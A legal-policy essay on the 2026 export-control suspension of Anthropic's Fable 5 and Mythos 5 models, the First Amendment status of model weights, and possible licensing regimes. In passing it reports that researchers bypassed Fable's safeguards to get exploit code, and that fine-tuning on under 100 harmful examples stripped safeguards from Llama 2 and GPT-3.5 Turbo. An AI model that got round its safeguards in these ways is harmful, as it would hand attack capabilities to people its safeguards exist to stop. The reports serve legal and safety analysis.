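The entry left out published weights, because the export rules have exempted published information since the free-speech disputes of the 1980s. A developer could have posted the weights of a model above the threshold for anyone to download, but would have needed a licence to send the same file privately to a laboratory in Brazil. By leaving out published weights, BIS avoided most of the First Amendment problem with open-weight releases, but it also left those releases uncontrolled.

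In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. BIS told its officials not to enforce it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that the text remained in the regulations because BIS had not yet published a formal notice. So when Commerce wanted to restrict an AI model in June 2026, it had no list entry that it was willing to enforce.

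### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back, a dispute first reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

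On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS can send such letters without public comment, and has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not permanent residents.

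Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

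The second provision fits the order badly because the order required a licence for everyone foreign, including a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian spy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. Under the first provision, the statute requires an interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo and three House colleagues from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process.

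Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the government gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but under *Junger* the government would still have had to answer them with its own evidence.

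Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26 with a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and let foreign nationals on its staff work with the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Commerce removed the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

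### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes this argument in detail.

Export law covers some exchanges in which nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. But the rule applies only if the engineer releases technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Fable's customers never held the program in any form, including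 object code.

BIS had given companies similar advice about cloud computing. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

The government's best reply may be distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Someone who copies a model's abilities this way has arguably obtained part of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS doesn't treat that possibility as a release. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so it would justify limits on suspicious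 accounts more easily than a ban that covers a paralegal in Toronto.

Another theory is that the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that this arguably covers a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon, which the user plainly does receive. But Lutnick restricted the whole models, and most of their answers have nothing to do with weapons, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous ones. The theory would also weaken the government's First Amendment position, because officials who say they are licensing answers for the information in them would find it much harder to call the licence content-neutral.

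Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to give BIS the power that Lutnick assumed it already had. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's use of an item over a network if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It was still pending at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Together, the bill and BIS's own opinions make the government's reading hard to defend, although a pending bill does not settle what existing law means, since legislators sometimes want to confirm a power an agency already has.

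The order had a stronger legal basis where Anthropic's foreign employees worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export law because they are the technology itself. He also points out that such a control might have kept some researchers who could fix the problem away from the model.

### The published-information exemption and the Berman Amendment

According to *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exemption for published software. That argument would have been awkward, because the company had never published the models' weights. It is stronger if the government maintains that giving access to a model counts as releasing it. Anthropic would then have released Fable 5 to anyone who opened an account, which starts to look like publication. Mythos 5 would not qualify even then, since only approved partners could use it.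 BIS can also write exceptions into the exemption, as it did for encryption software and files for 3D-printed guns.

The Berman Amendment is harder to get around, because Congress wrote it into a statute. It limits the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), under which presidents impose most economic sanctions. Congress adopted the amendment in 1988 to keep embargoes from blocking books, films and other "informational materials," and in 1994 extended it to any format or medium. It bars the President from regulating such materials even indirectly, except some that export law controls on security grounds.

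In 2020 two federal judges relied on the Berman Amendment to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The app's users were exchanging videos, which are informational materials protected by that amendment, so neither judge had to decide whether the restrictions also violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court considered a First Amendment challenge only after Congress passed a separate statute in 2024, to which the Berman Amendment did not apply.

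A model's written answers look like informational materials, and someone could argue that the model itself does too. But Lutnick relied on the 2018 export statute, which has no exemption for such materials. The objection would have been far stronger if he had used emergency powers under IEEPA. It was still relevant, because BIS lists IEEPA among the sources of authority for its regulations, including the 2025 rule on weights. A court would have had to decide whether the order depended on IEEPA.

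### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported.

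Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export statute and IEEPA allow and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion's main speech-related argument was also statutory. It argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials under the Berman Amendment. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

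The order ended a week after Legion filed its case, and Legion dropped the case before any judge decided the question it raised. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (reprinted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)).

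### The free-speech case against the order

The Electronic Frontier Foundation compared the order to the encryption controls it had fought in the 1990s. It argued that code is still speech and that people need the best software tools to express themselves. It added that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them on their own, without clear and fair standards.

The comparison with encryption is weaker than EFF suggests. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish code he had written for other people to read, whereas Anthropic kept its code private and sold access to a service. EFF's argument about standards is stronger, because Lutnick named no test for granting a licence and set no deadline for deciding. If the First Amendment covers access to a model, the order had much the same faults that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption rules, and a judge could have struck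 it down without deciding how dangerous Fable 5 was.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that "AI tools are speech." It argued that a model represents its developers' choices and gives users countless ways to express themselves, so the government should not let one official suppress it. The point about developers' choices helps Anthropic more than it helps customers. Users would have a stronger argument if they compared the model to the newspapers' ink in *Minneapolis Star*. But they could still use Anthropic's older models and every competing product, and a court applying intermediate scrutiny would count that against them.

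Both groups also objected that Commerce had singled out one company. EFF said that comparable models from other developers faced only voluntary testing, and a separate Cato Institute article argued that if such restrictions were legal and necessary, the administration should have applied them to those models too. The Supreme Court accepted special treatment of TikTok because the evidence showed that it posed a special danger. If Anthropic's tests were right, the evidence here indicated that its models did not.

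Singling out a company can also suggest retaliation. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Yet the case for retaliation was weaker than in the blacklisting dispute, because Amazon's report gave Commerce a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions.

### The case for the government

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, found the order "facially plausible" but the Pentagon's blacklist legally dubious. Export controls have covered intangible technology for decades. The export lawyer Loveless, presenting the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, writes that if officials believe foreigners can use a bypass to obtain dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details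 later.

The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly about gun files, but those files would have stayed online forever once Defense Distributed posted them. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off at any time, so waiting a few days for better evidence would not have made its release permanent, although an attacker could have done damage in the meantime. The argument for acting first is strongest in the opening days of a crisis and would not support a permanent licensing system.

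Against a First Amendment claim, the government could argue that the order depended on who used the models, not on what anyone said. It could also argue that foreigners outside the country have no First Amendment rights of their own, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020). Americans do have a right to receive information from abroad and to speak to foreigners, so this second argument would not defeat every claim. It would rule out a claim by Legion's developers in Canada, but not necessarily one by Legion itself.

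Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release. Days before the order, its chief executive had called for that power, along with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company objected that no statute had set out a fair process.

### Carrying out an agreement by letter

A President could agree with China that neither country's companies will offer models above a certain level of ability until both governments have reviewed them. Commerce could enforce the agreement by sending letters to a handful of American developers, and the models could be offline that evening. Congress would not need to vote if existing law gave Commerce the authority.

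Authority over exports would give Commerce less power than the agreement required, because training a model in Texas is not an export, and neither is an American's use of an American model at home. The June order reached Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. During the dispute, the company changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, which suggests that a similar order might not cut off most Americans' access.

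A court would probably consider these statutory limits first, because judges avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. If it held that answering a prompt is not an export, the restriction would fall without a ruling on whether access to a model is protected speech. The President would then need new legislation from Congress. If Congress passed something like the Remote Access Security Act, courts could no longer avoid the First Amendment question. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cautions that the bill's reach over AI models depends on how Congress words it.

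Challengers might have trouble getting the statutory argument heard because the 2018 export statute limits ordinary judicial review. They would have to make the narrower claim that the agency acted clearly outside its powers. Constitutional claims, as in *Karn*, would not face that limit, so a careful plaintiff would also plead a First Amendment violation, even if the argument about the word "export" were stronger.

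The developer may not want to bring a First Amendment challenge. Anthropic got its models back by cooperating, and OpenAI limited the first release of a new model the same month at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had called pre-release review voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement, but after the June 12 export order every developer knew what could happen to a company that refused a request. The rule in *Vullo* against such threats helps a developer only if releasing the model is protected speech and the developer is willing to argue that in court.

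Customers have more reason to sue, but their claim is weaker. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court said that people who assert a right to hear someone else's speech need a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. Legion's contract might supply that connection, but a contract to use software does not itself give Legion a speech right, and a court would still have to accept that Anthropic was speaking through the model. The protected speech was easy to identify in the blacklisting case because Anthropic had publicly criticized the government.

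Legion had lost a business tool, but an American researcher would have a speech interest of her own to assert in court if she were halfway through a study of Fable 5's behaviour that she planned to publish and could not finish it with any other model.

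## A ban or licence on releasing model weights

The June 2026 order applied to models that Anthropic ran on its own servers, so it cut customers off from a service but did not stop anyone from publishing model weights. A treaty could go further and require the United States to ban the unlicensed release of weights for models above a set level of ability. Suppose Congress makes such a release a crime, and a university laboratory has trained a model above that level and wants to post it for anyone to download. No court has decided whether the First Amendment covers that upload, and lawyers who have studied the question disagree.

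### Why weights might not be speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that code counts as speech only when people use it much as they use other kinds of communication. To contrast source code with weights, he prints both for a toy model. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it with other software. Typical models have billions of these numbers. In his view, people share weights so that a machine can carry out inference (applying the model to an input).

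Scientific data is a possible counterexample, since hardly anyone can read the raw output of a seismograph either. Rozenshtein replies that people use such data to describe the world but mainly use weights to make a computer do something.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone posted weights as a protest against AI regulation, a court would apply the *O'Brien* test, and the government could still win. People might also need the weights to use a model. The government can't ban the sale of a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and a ban on weights could violate users' rights in the same way. He thinks this second exception matters little, because most people use models over the internet.

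But users can do things with weights that they cannot do through a website. A company that hosts a model decides which questions the model will refuse. Mark and Scher give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain R1 to answer such questions and released the new version in 2025.

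Weights have an even weaker claim to protection if a model's answers are nobody's speech. Salib reasons that a chatbot can produce opinions that neither its makers nor its users hold. He likens its makers to parents, who are not the speakers of their child's words, and its users to people who ask someone else a question and get an answer that isn't their own speech. Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield applied similar reasoning to weights in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They pointed out that no human writes weights, and that leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin explaining one medium-sized model. The experts' work also supports the argument for protection, because they were studying the weights to learn from them.

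### Why weights might be speech

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) makes the boldest argument for protection. Paradis separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Courts usually let the government regulate the distribution of instructions under the *O'Brien* test. But a language model's weights encode statistical patterns in a huge body of text, and that text is pure speech. People also choose the text and decide how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis concludes that weights deserve the same protection as the text and the editorial choices that went into them.

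He illustrates the point with two imaginary models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC's. They would give very different answers because their makers had chosen different material. He does not think it matters that people can't read a model's raw numbers, since they can't read the pits on a CD either.

The CD comparison is imperfect because a CD player reproduces the song the musician recorded, while a language model mostly writes sentences that appear nowhere in its training text. The social media companies in *NetChoice* showed users the posts they had selected, but someone who downloads weights does not receive a readable collection of the training material. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in a concurrence in that case that letting an AI tool make such choices might weaken the connection to any human's expression.

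Developments since 2024 help both sides. Developers now rely heavily on rewarding models for completing tasks such as fixing software. This training has little to do with selecting text. But some developers also write documents describing the values a model should have and use them in training. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of these documents raises First Amendment problems. A developer that trained a model on such a document could point to a message that people wrote, but it would still have to show that publishing the weights communicates it.

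Paradis limits the argument to language models. He assumes that a model of protein folding would get whatever protection scientific data gets.

### The argument from research

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on open-weight models. According to Rozenshtein, a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the software organisation Mozilla warned that export controls on published weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue." This argument depends on scientists using weights to communicate with one another, so a court could accept it without finding that weights are a compilation of speech. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

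CDT (2024) described this research in its own submission. An auditor who can only question a model and read its answers has to search for problems by trial and error. An auditor who has the weights can trace which parts of a question most affected the answer. Researchers can also alter particular weights and see how the model's behaviour changes.

One of CDT's examples is a study of dialect in which GPT-4 was more likely to suggest the death penalty for defendants whose statements were in African American English. The researchers also wanted to compare how strongly different models associated certain adjectives with African Americans. They could not do this for GPT-4 because the test needed probabilities for every adjective, and OpenAI's interface provided only the five most likely words or word fragments.

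Evidence like this would help the laboratory under the Third Circuit's test, but it doesn't settle the question. Scientists also study viruses, and nobody thinks handing over a virus is speech. The laboratory would have a stronger argument if it connected the weights to its written report, as Eric Corley connected the DVD program to his article.

### Positions in between

Several recent writers reject both the view that the First Amendment always protects model weights and the view that it never does. Mark and Scher think it probably does not protect weights, but they advise legislators to plan as if AI models had strong protection. Their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), is useful but, by its own account, a starting point in a field outside the expertise of the MIRI team that supervised it.

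*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats the release of weights as conduct, because weights are mainly functional and people do not use them to communicate. It assigns free-speech rights to the people who read a model's answers. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) also focuses on answers, which it argues are speech rather than conduct. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

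These positions depend on different premises. Rozenshtein's view requires a court to judge weights by their main use and disregard the minority of people who study them. Paradis's view requires a court to accept that text remains speech after a computer has reduced it to statistics. Trevino and Nikolich's view requires a court to treat a model's answers separately from its weights. That is difficult if a user cannot get the answers any other way, and in *Minneapolis Star* the Supreme Court protected newspapers from a special tax on ink even though ink itself carries no message.

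A cautious court might avoid choosing among these theories by assuming that the First Amendment applies and then deciding whether the statute survives, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. The laboratory could still lose. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay written after the June order, accepts that code is technically speech but points out that the government already regulates many forms of speech.

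### Three possible thresholds

If the First Amendment applies, the level of scrutiny would depend heavily on how Congress decides which models need a licence.

| Threshold | Example of a rule | What officials would check | Likely scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Records of the training run | Intermediate |
| Dangerous capability | A licence for models that can break into secure networks or help a novice make a pathogen | Results of safety tests | Intermediate or strict, depending on the capability |
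| What the model says | A licence only for models that avoid "harmful" political claims | The model's answers on a subject | Strict |

Paradis would apply strict scrutiny even to a threshold based on computing power. He compares a model's size to the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. But the Supreme Court applied a less strict test to a rule about musical sound in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989). New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The performers objected that this interfered with their artistic control, but the Court treated the rule as content-neutral and upheld it. A limit on a model's size would likewise affect expression regardless of its message.

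A computing threshold is a poor measure of danger. A large model might only translate novels, while a developer could give a small model many of a larger one's abilities by training it on the larger model's answers. As algorithms improve, developers will also need less computation to reach the same ability. Intermediate scrutiny does not require a perfect fit, but challengers could argue that a fixed threshold would soon miss many of the models Congress feared while still burdening harmless ones.

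### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold targets the danger more directly. California's legislature passed a bill with a version of this threshold, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain catastrophic capabilities or to take precautions against misuse. In the Lawfare article, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended the bill as a rule about what weights do rather than what they express, and argued that it needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

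Their argument fits some capabilities better than others. A model that can break into a hospital's network by itself can cause harm without anyone reading what it writes. That is close to *Corley*, where the court upheld an order against a program because of what it made a computer do. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen causes harm only if a person reads the explanation and follows it. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court applied more than intermediate scrutiny because the law prohibited teaching people a "specific skill." An official testing a model for pathogen instructions would be checking for something similar.

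Mark and Scher see a "legitimate chance" that a court would treat text-based safety tests as content-based. They think such tests could survive strict scrutiny, relying partly on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign donations. The majority said that a law must be narrowly tailored, not "perfectly tailored." Mark and Scher also compare an open-weight release to the training that the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to give terrorist groups, since both could save dangerous people time and money. They expect this comparison to work better for biological weapons than for the fear that humans will lose control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

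The comparison with *Humanitarian Law Project* has a serious weakness, because a laboratory that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with a designated terrorist group. The government would have a stronger argument if it relied on test results showing what the model adds to a novice's abilities.

Safety requirements could also change what a model says about other subjects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes led them to give malicious responses in conversations unrelated to code. Critics could argue that training a model to pass the government's tests might unintentionally change the political views it expresses. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the result a model must achieve and leaving the training method to the developer.

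A threshold for persuasive ability would be harder to defend than one for hacking. Testers would have to measure how well a model changes people's minds, which the First Amendment protects when people do it. The government might focus on fraud, but a general limit on persuasive models would look like a limit on effective argument.

### Licences that depend on what a model says

Officials in China vet models for political content. Paradis explains that Chinese rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values" and ban output that undermines national unity or social stability. If an agreement with China defined dangerous models partly by their effect on "social stability", Congress could not simply copy that definition into American law. The three professors who defended SB 1047 agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

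Calling the rule a safety standard would not save it, just as calling talk therapy a treatment did not save Colorado's law in *Chiles*. A capability test would also be vulnerable if the testers gave a model a lower score because of opinions in its output.

Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A threshold covering only harm that a model can cause by acting on computers or machines probably has the best chance of surviving in court. It would leave out some of the information that worries biologists, for which Congress might need a separate rule backed by stronger evidence.

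### What the licence would need

Vagle's advice to include speech protections whether or not weights are speech makes practical sense. If weights are speech, a court could strike down a licence that lacks those protections, however dangerous the model is. If they are not, the protections would slow the government down and limit its flexibility somewhat, but it could still refuse a dangerous release. Mark and Scher list four such protections for AI licences: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

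A clear standard would name the tests and state which results require refusing a licence. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did neither. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from the risk frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for themselves. These frameworks could supply categories of danger, but the companies can revise them at any time, so Congress or the agency would have to adopt a fixed version. If an international body updated the tests, the agency would need to publish the new version before applying it to a developer.

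Models are harder to review quickly than films. Maryland's censors could watch a film in an evening, while carefully testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work could take months. Delay also hurts the developer. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) reports that open models often trail closed ones by only about three months, so a ninety-day review would roughly double the gap. The agency could save time by starting its tests during training. Congress could then set a short final deadline that the agency could not extend on its own.

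The statute would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. With automatic approval, a dangerous model could be released irreversibly because the agency was overworked, while automatic refusal would let officials suppress a model by doing nothing. The statute could instead follow *Freedman v. Maryland* and require the agency to either grant the licence or go to court by the deadline. The developer would then have to wait only a short time, under a judge's supervision.

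Mark and Scher's proposal is less clear about the burden of proof. They model their system on agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, where a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. Yet under their list of protections, the government would have to justify each refusal. Congress could combine these ideas by requiring the developer to submit the model and its test results, and the agency to then prove in court that the model crosses the threshold.

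The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted fewer safeguards than *Freedman* required. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices said the city did not have to go to court and prove its case each time it refused a licence, because officials were checking applicants' general qualifications rather than judging the content of any speech. A licence based on computing power resembles that scheme, so it might not need every *Freedman* safeguard. If officials instead read a model's answers and decide which are too dangerous, they are acting like Maryland's film censors in *Freedman*, and Congress should include all the safeguards.

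A court would probably treat a licence as a ban if no open model could ever get one. Nobel and colleagues point out that open-weight developers could not have met some of SB 1047's requirements, because they cannot monitor, update or repair copies that other people have downloaded. The Lawfare article agrees that officials could not lawfully set impossible standards on purpose or reject safety certificates without reading them. But it argues that a genuine safety test can be lawful even if no current model passes it, just as a ban on fires during a drought can lawfully stop protesters from burning effigies.

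Congress could soften the restriction by letting approved researchers study an unlicensed model's weights in a secure facility. That would help show that the law leaves room for scientific work, but it would not satisfy a researcher who wanted anyone to be able to check the results. If the statute covered only weights, the laboratory could still publish its paper and training code. Nobel and colleagues argue that lawmakers should consider each component of an AI system separately instead of treating models as either open or closed.

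Finally, the agency would need explicit authority. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could restructure a major part of the economy. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could impose a general restriction on open-weight releases, so a President could not safely rely on existing statutes to carry out this part of the treaty.

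### Models released abroad

An American licensing law would not stop a laboratory in Paris or Hangzhou from publishing weights. A foreign government that joined the treaty could stop its own developers, and Americans would probably have no First Amendment claim against that government. If a country stays outside the treaty or fails to enforce it, Congress might forbid Americans to download, host or run models released there.

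The foreign developer could not object on free-speech grounds. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) concerned a rule that groups receiving American money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that foreign organisations working abroad had no First Amendment right to refuse, even if they were affiliated with American groups.

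Americans who want the model also have First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court unanimously struck down a law under which the Post Office held "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad, except for sealed letters, and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont had sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that people such as teachers and public officials might be afraid to ask the government for material it had labelled propaganda.

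Lamont held that having to return a postcard to receive foreign propaganda was too great a burden, and a criminal penalty for downloading weights is a much greater one. But the mail in that case was a magazine, and the government would argue that weights are more like an imported machine. Under Trevino and Nikolich's approach, an American's right would cover the model's answers rather than the file. The government could also argue that Americans can get similar answers from licensed models. That argument is weak when someone is studying how a particular Chinese model handles political questions, because another model's answers would be no substitute.

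The government would probably also cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). Officials had refused to let the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel enter the United States to speak at universities. The Supreme Court accepted that the American professors who had invited him had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but it upheld the refusal because officials had given a legitimate reason. The decision rests on the government's unusually broad power over immigration, so it would help less in defending a law about files that Americans keep on their own computers.

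Masnick (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had considered banning or limiting open models, and that supporters of action against Chinese AI were using arguments similar to those made against TikTok. Nvidia organised an open letter against such restrictions, which OpenAI and Google later signed. Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), the government's complaints concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights. Officials can punish fraud and smuggling without restricting what Americans may download.

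*TikTok* gives limited support to a ban on Chinese weights, because the Court based that decision on concerns about data collection. A model running on an American's computer with no internet connection sends nothing to its developer. The government would need a different reason, such as evidence that the model had a hidden tendency to write insecure software. If officials instead banned the model because its answers contained Chinese propaganda, the ban would resemble the law that the Court struck down in *Lamont*.

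A treaty threshold that applied equally to American and foreign models would be easier to defend than a ban on Chinese ones. The government could argue that it was enforcing one safety standard, and that exempting foreign models would let an American developer evade the law by publishing through an office abroad.

### When copies are already online

The government's interest is strongest before the first release. A rule against reposting a model that thousands of people already have would prevent much less harm, and the California decision on DeCSS would help anyone who challenged the rule. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

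The availability of similar models also matters, because *Junger* requires evidence that a restriction does some good. CDT recommends measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, smaller models and the internet. The framework it cites also covers existing defences, new defences people could build, and the assumptions behind the estimate. A court could use the framework to organise the evidence.

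In 2024 CDT found that no one had yet made an adequate case that open models pose a substantial marginal risk. It listed open models from the United Arab Emirates, China, France and England that would remain available whatever the United States did. That finding is now out of date, because models have become much more capable, particularly at hacking. But if an equally capable foreign model is already online, the government must still explain what it gains by stopping a laboratory from releasing its own. A treaty that most leading AI countries obeyed would make that easier.

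Challengers would also cite the government's own earlier statement against a ban or licence. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that when the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted published weights from its January 2025 rule, it said their benefits "currently outweigh the risks." The word "currently" allows officials to revise that judgment, but they would need to show what had changed.

Challengers could also argue that closed models are dangerous too. CDT cites an experiment in which fewer than 100 harmful examples undid most of the safeguards in both an open model, Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) argued that outsiders cannot detect every failure in a closed model, while many researchers can examine an open one and help fix it. The government's best answer is that OpenAI can close an abusive user's account or withdraw a model.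 CDT acknowledges that people can keep using an old open model after its developer releases a safer version.

The government would have trouble acting against people who already hold copies. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, although it could forbid their sale. The Court later made an exception for child sexual abuse images, allowing a ban on possessing them. Still, if weights are speech, Congress would need an exceptional reason to make a student delete a lawfully downloaded model.

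Once a model is widely available, Congress could instead regulate the companies whose large data centres run it for thousands of users at a time. Those companies are easier to find than people with copies on their laptops. A limit on running a dangerous model at that scale would also be easier to defend as a rule about conduct, because researchers could still study and share the weights.

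## A ban on publishing AI research: the Pentagon Papers and The Progressive

The First Amendment applies to any law against publishing a research paper, because a paper is plainly speech, whether or not model weights are. The dispute is about what could justify such a law.

Suppose the government learns of two unpublished papers and asks a judge to block their publication. In the first, the training paper, a computer scientist describes a method that halves the computation needed to train a language model, which Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty would restrict. In the second, the weapon paper, a biologist gives steps complete enough for a trained reader to turn a virus into a weapon.

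### Troop movements and other exceptions

Jay Near published a Minneapolis weekly in which he accused the police chief of graft and illicit dealings with gangsters. A Minnesota law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge permanently barred Near from publishing one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed that order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom is to prevent restraints before publication, and that the proper remedy for abuses is punishment afterwards.

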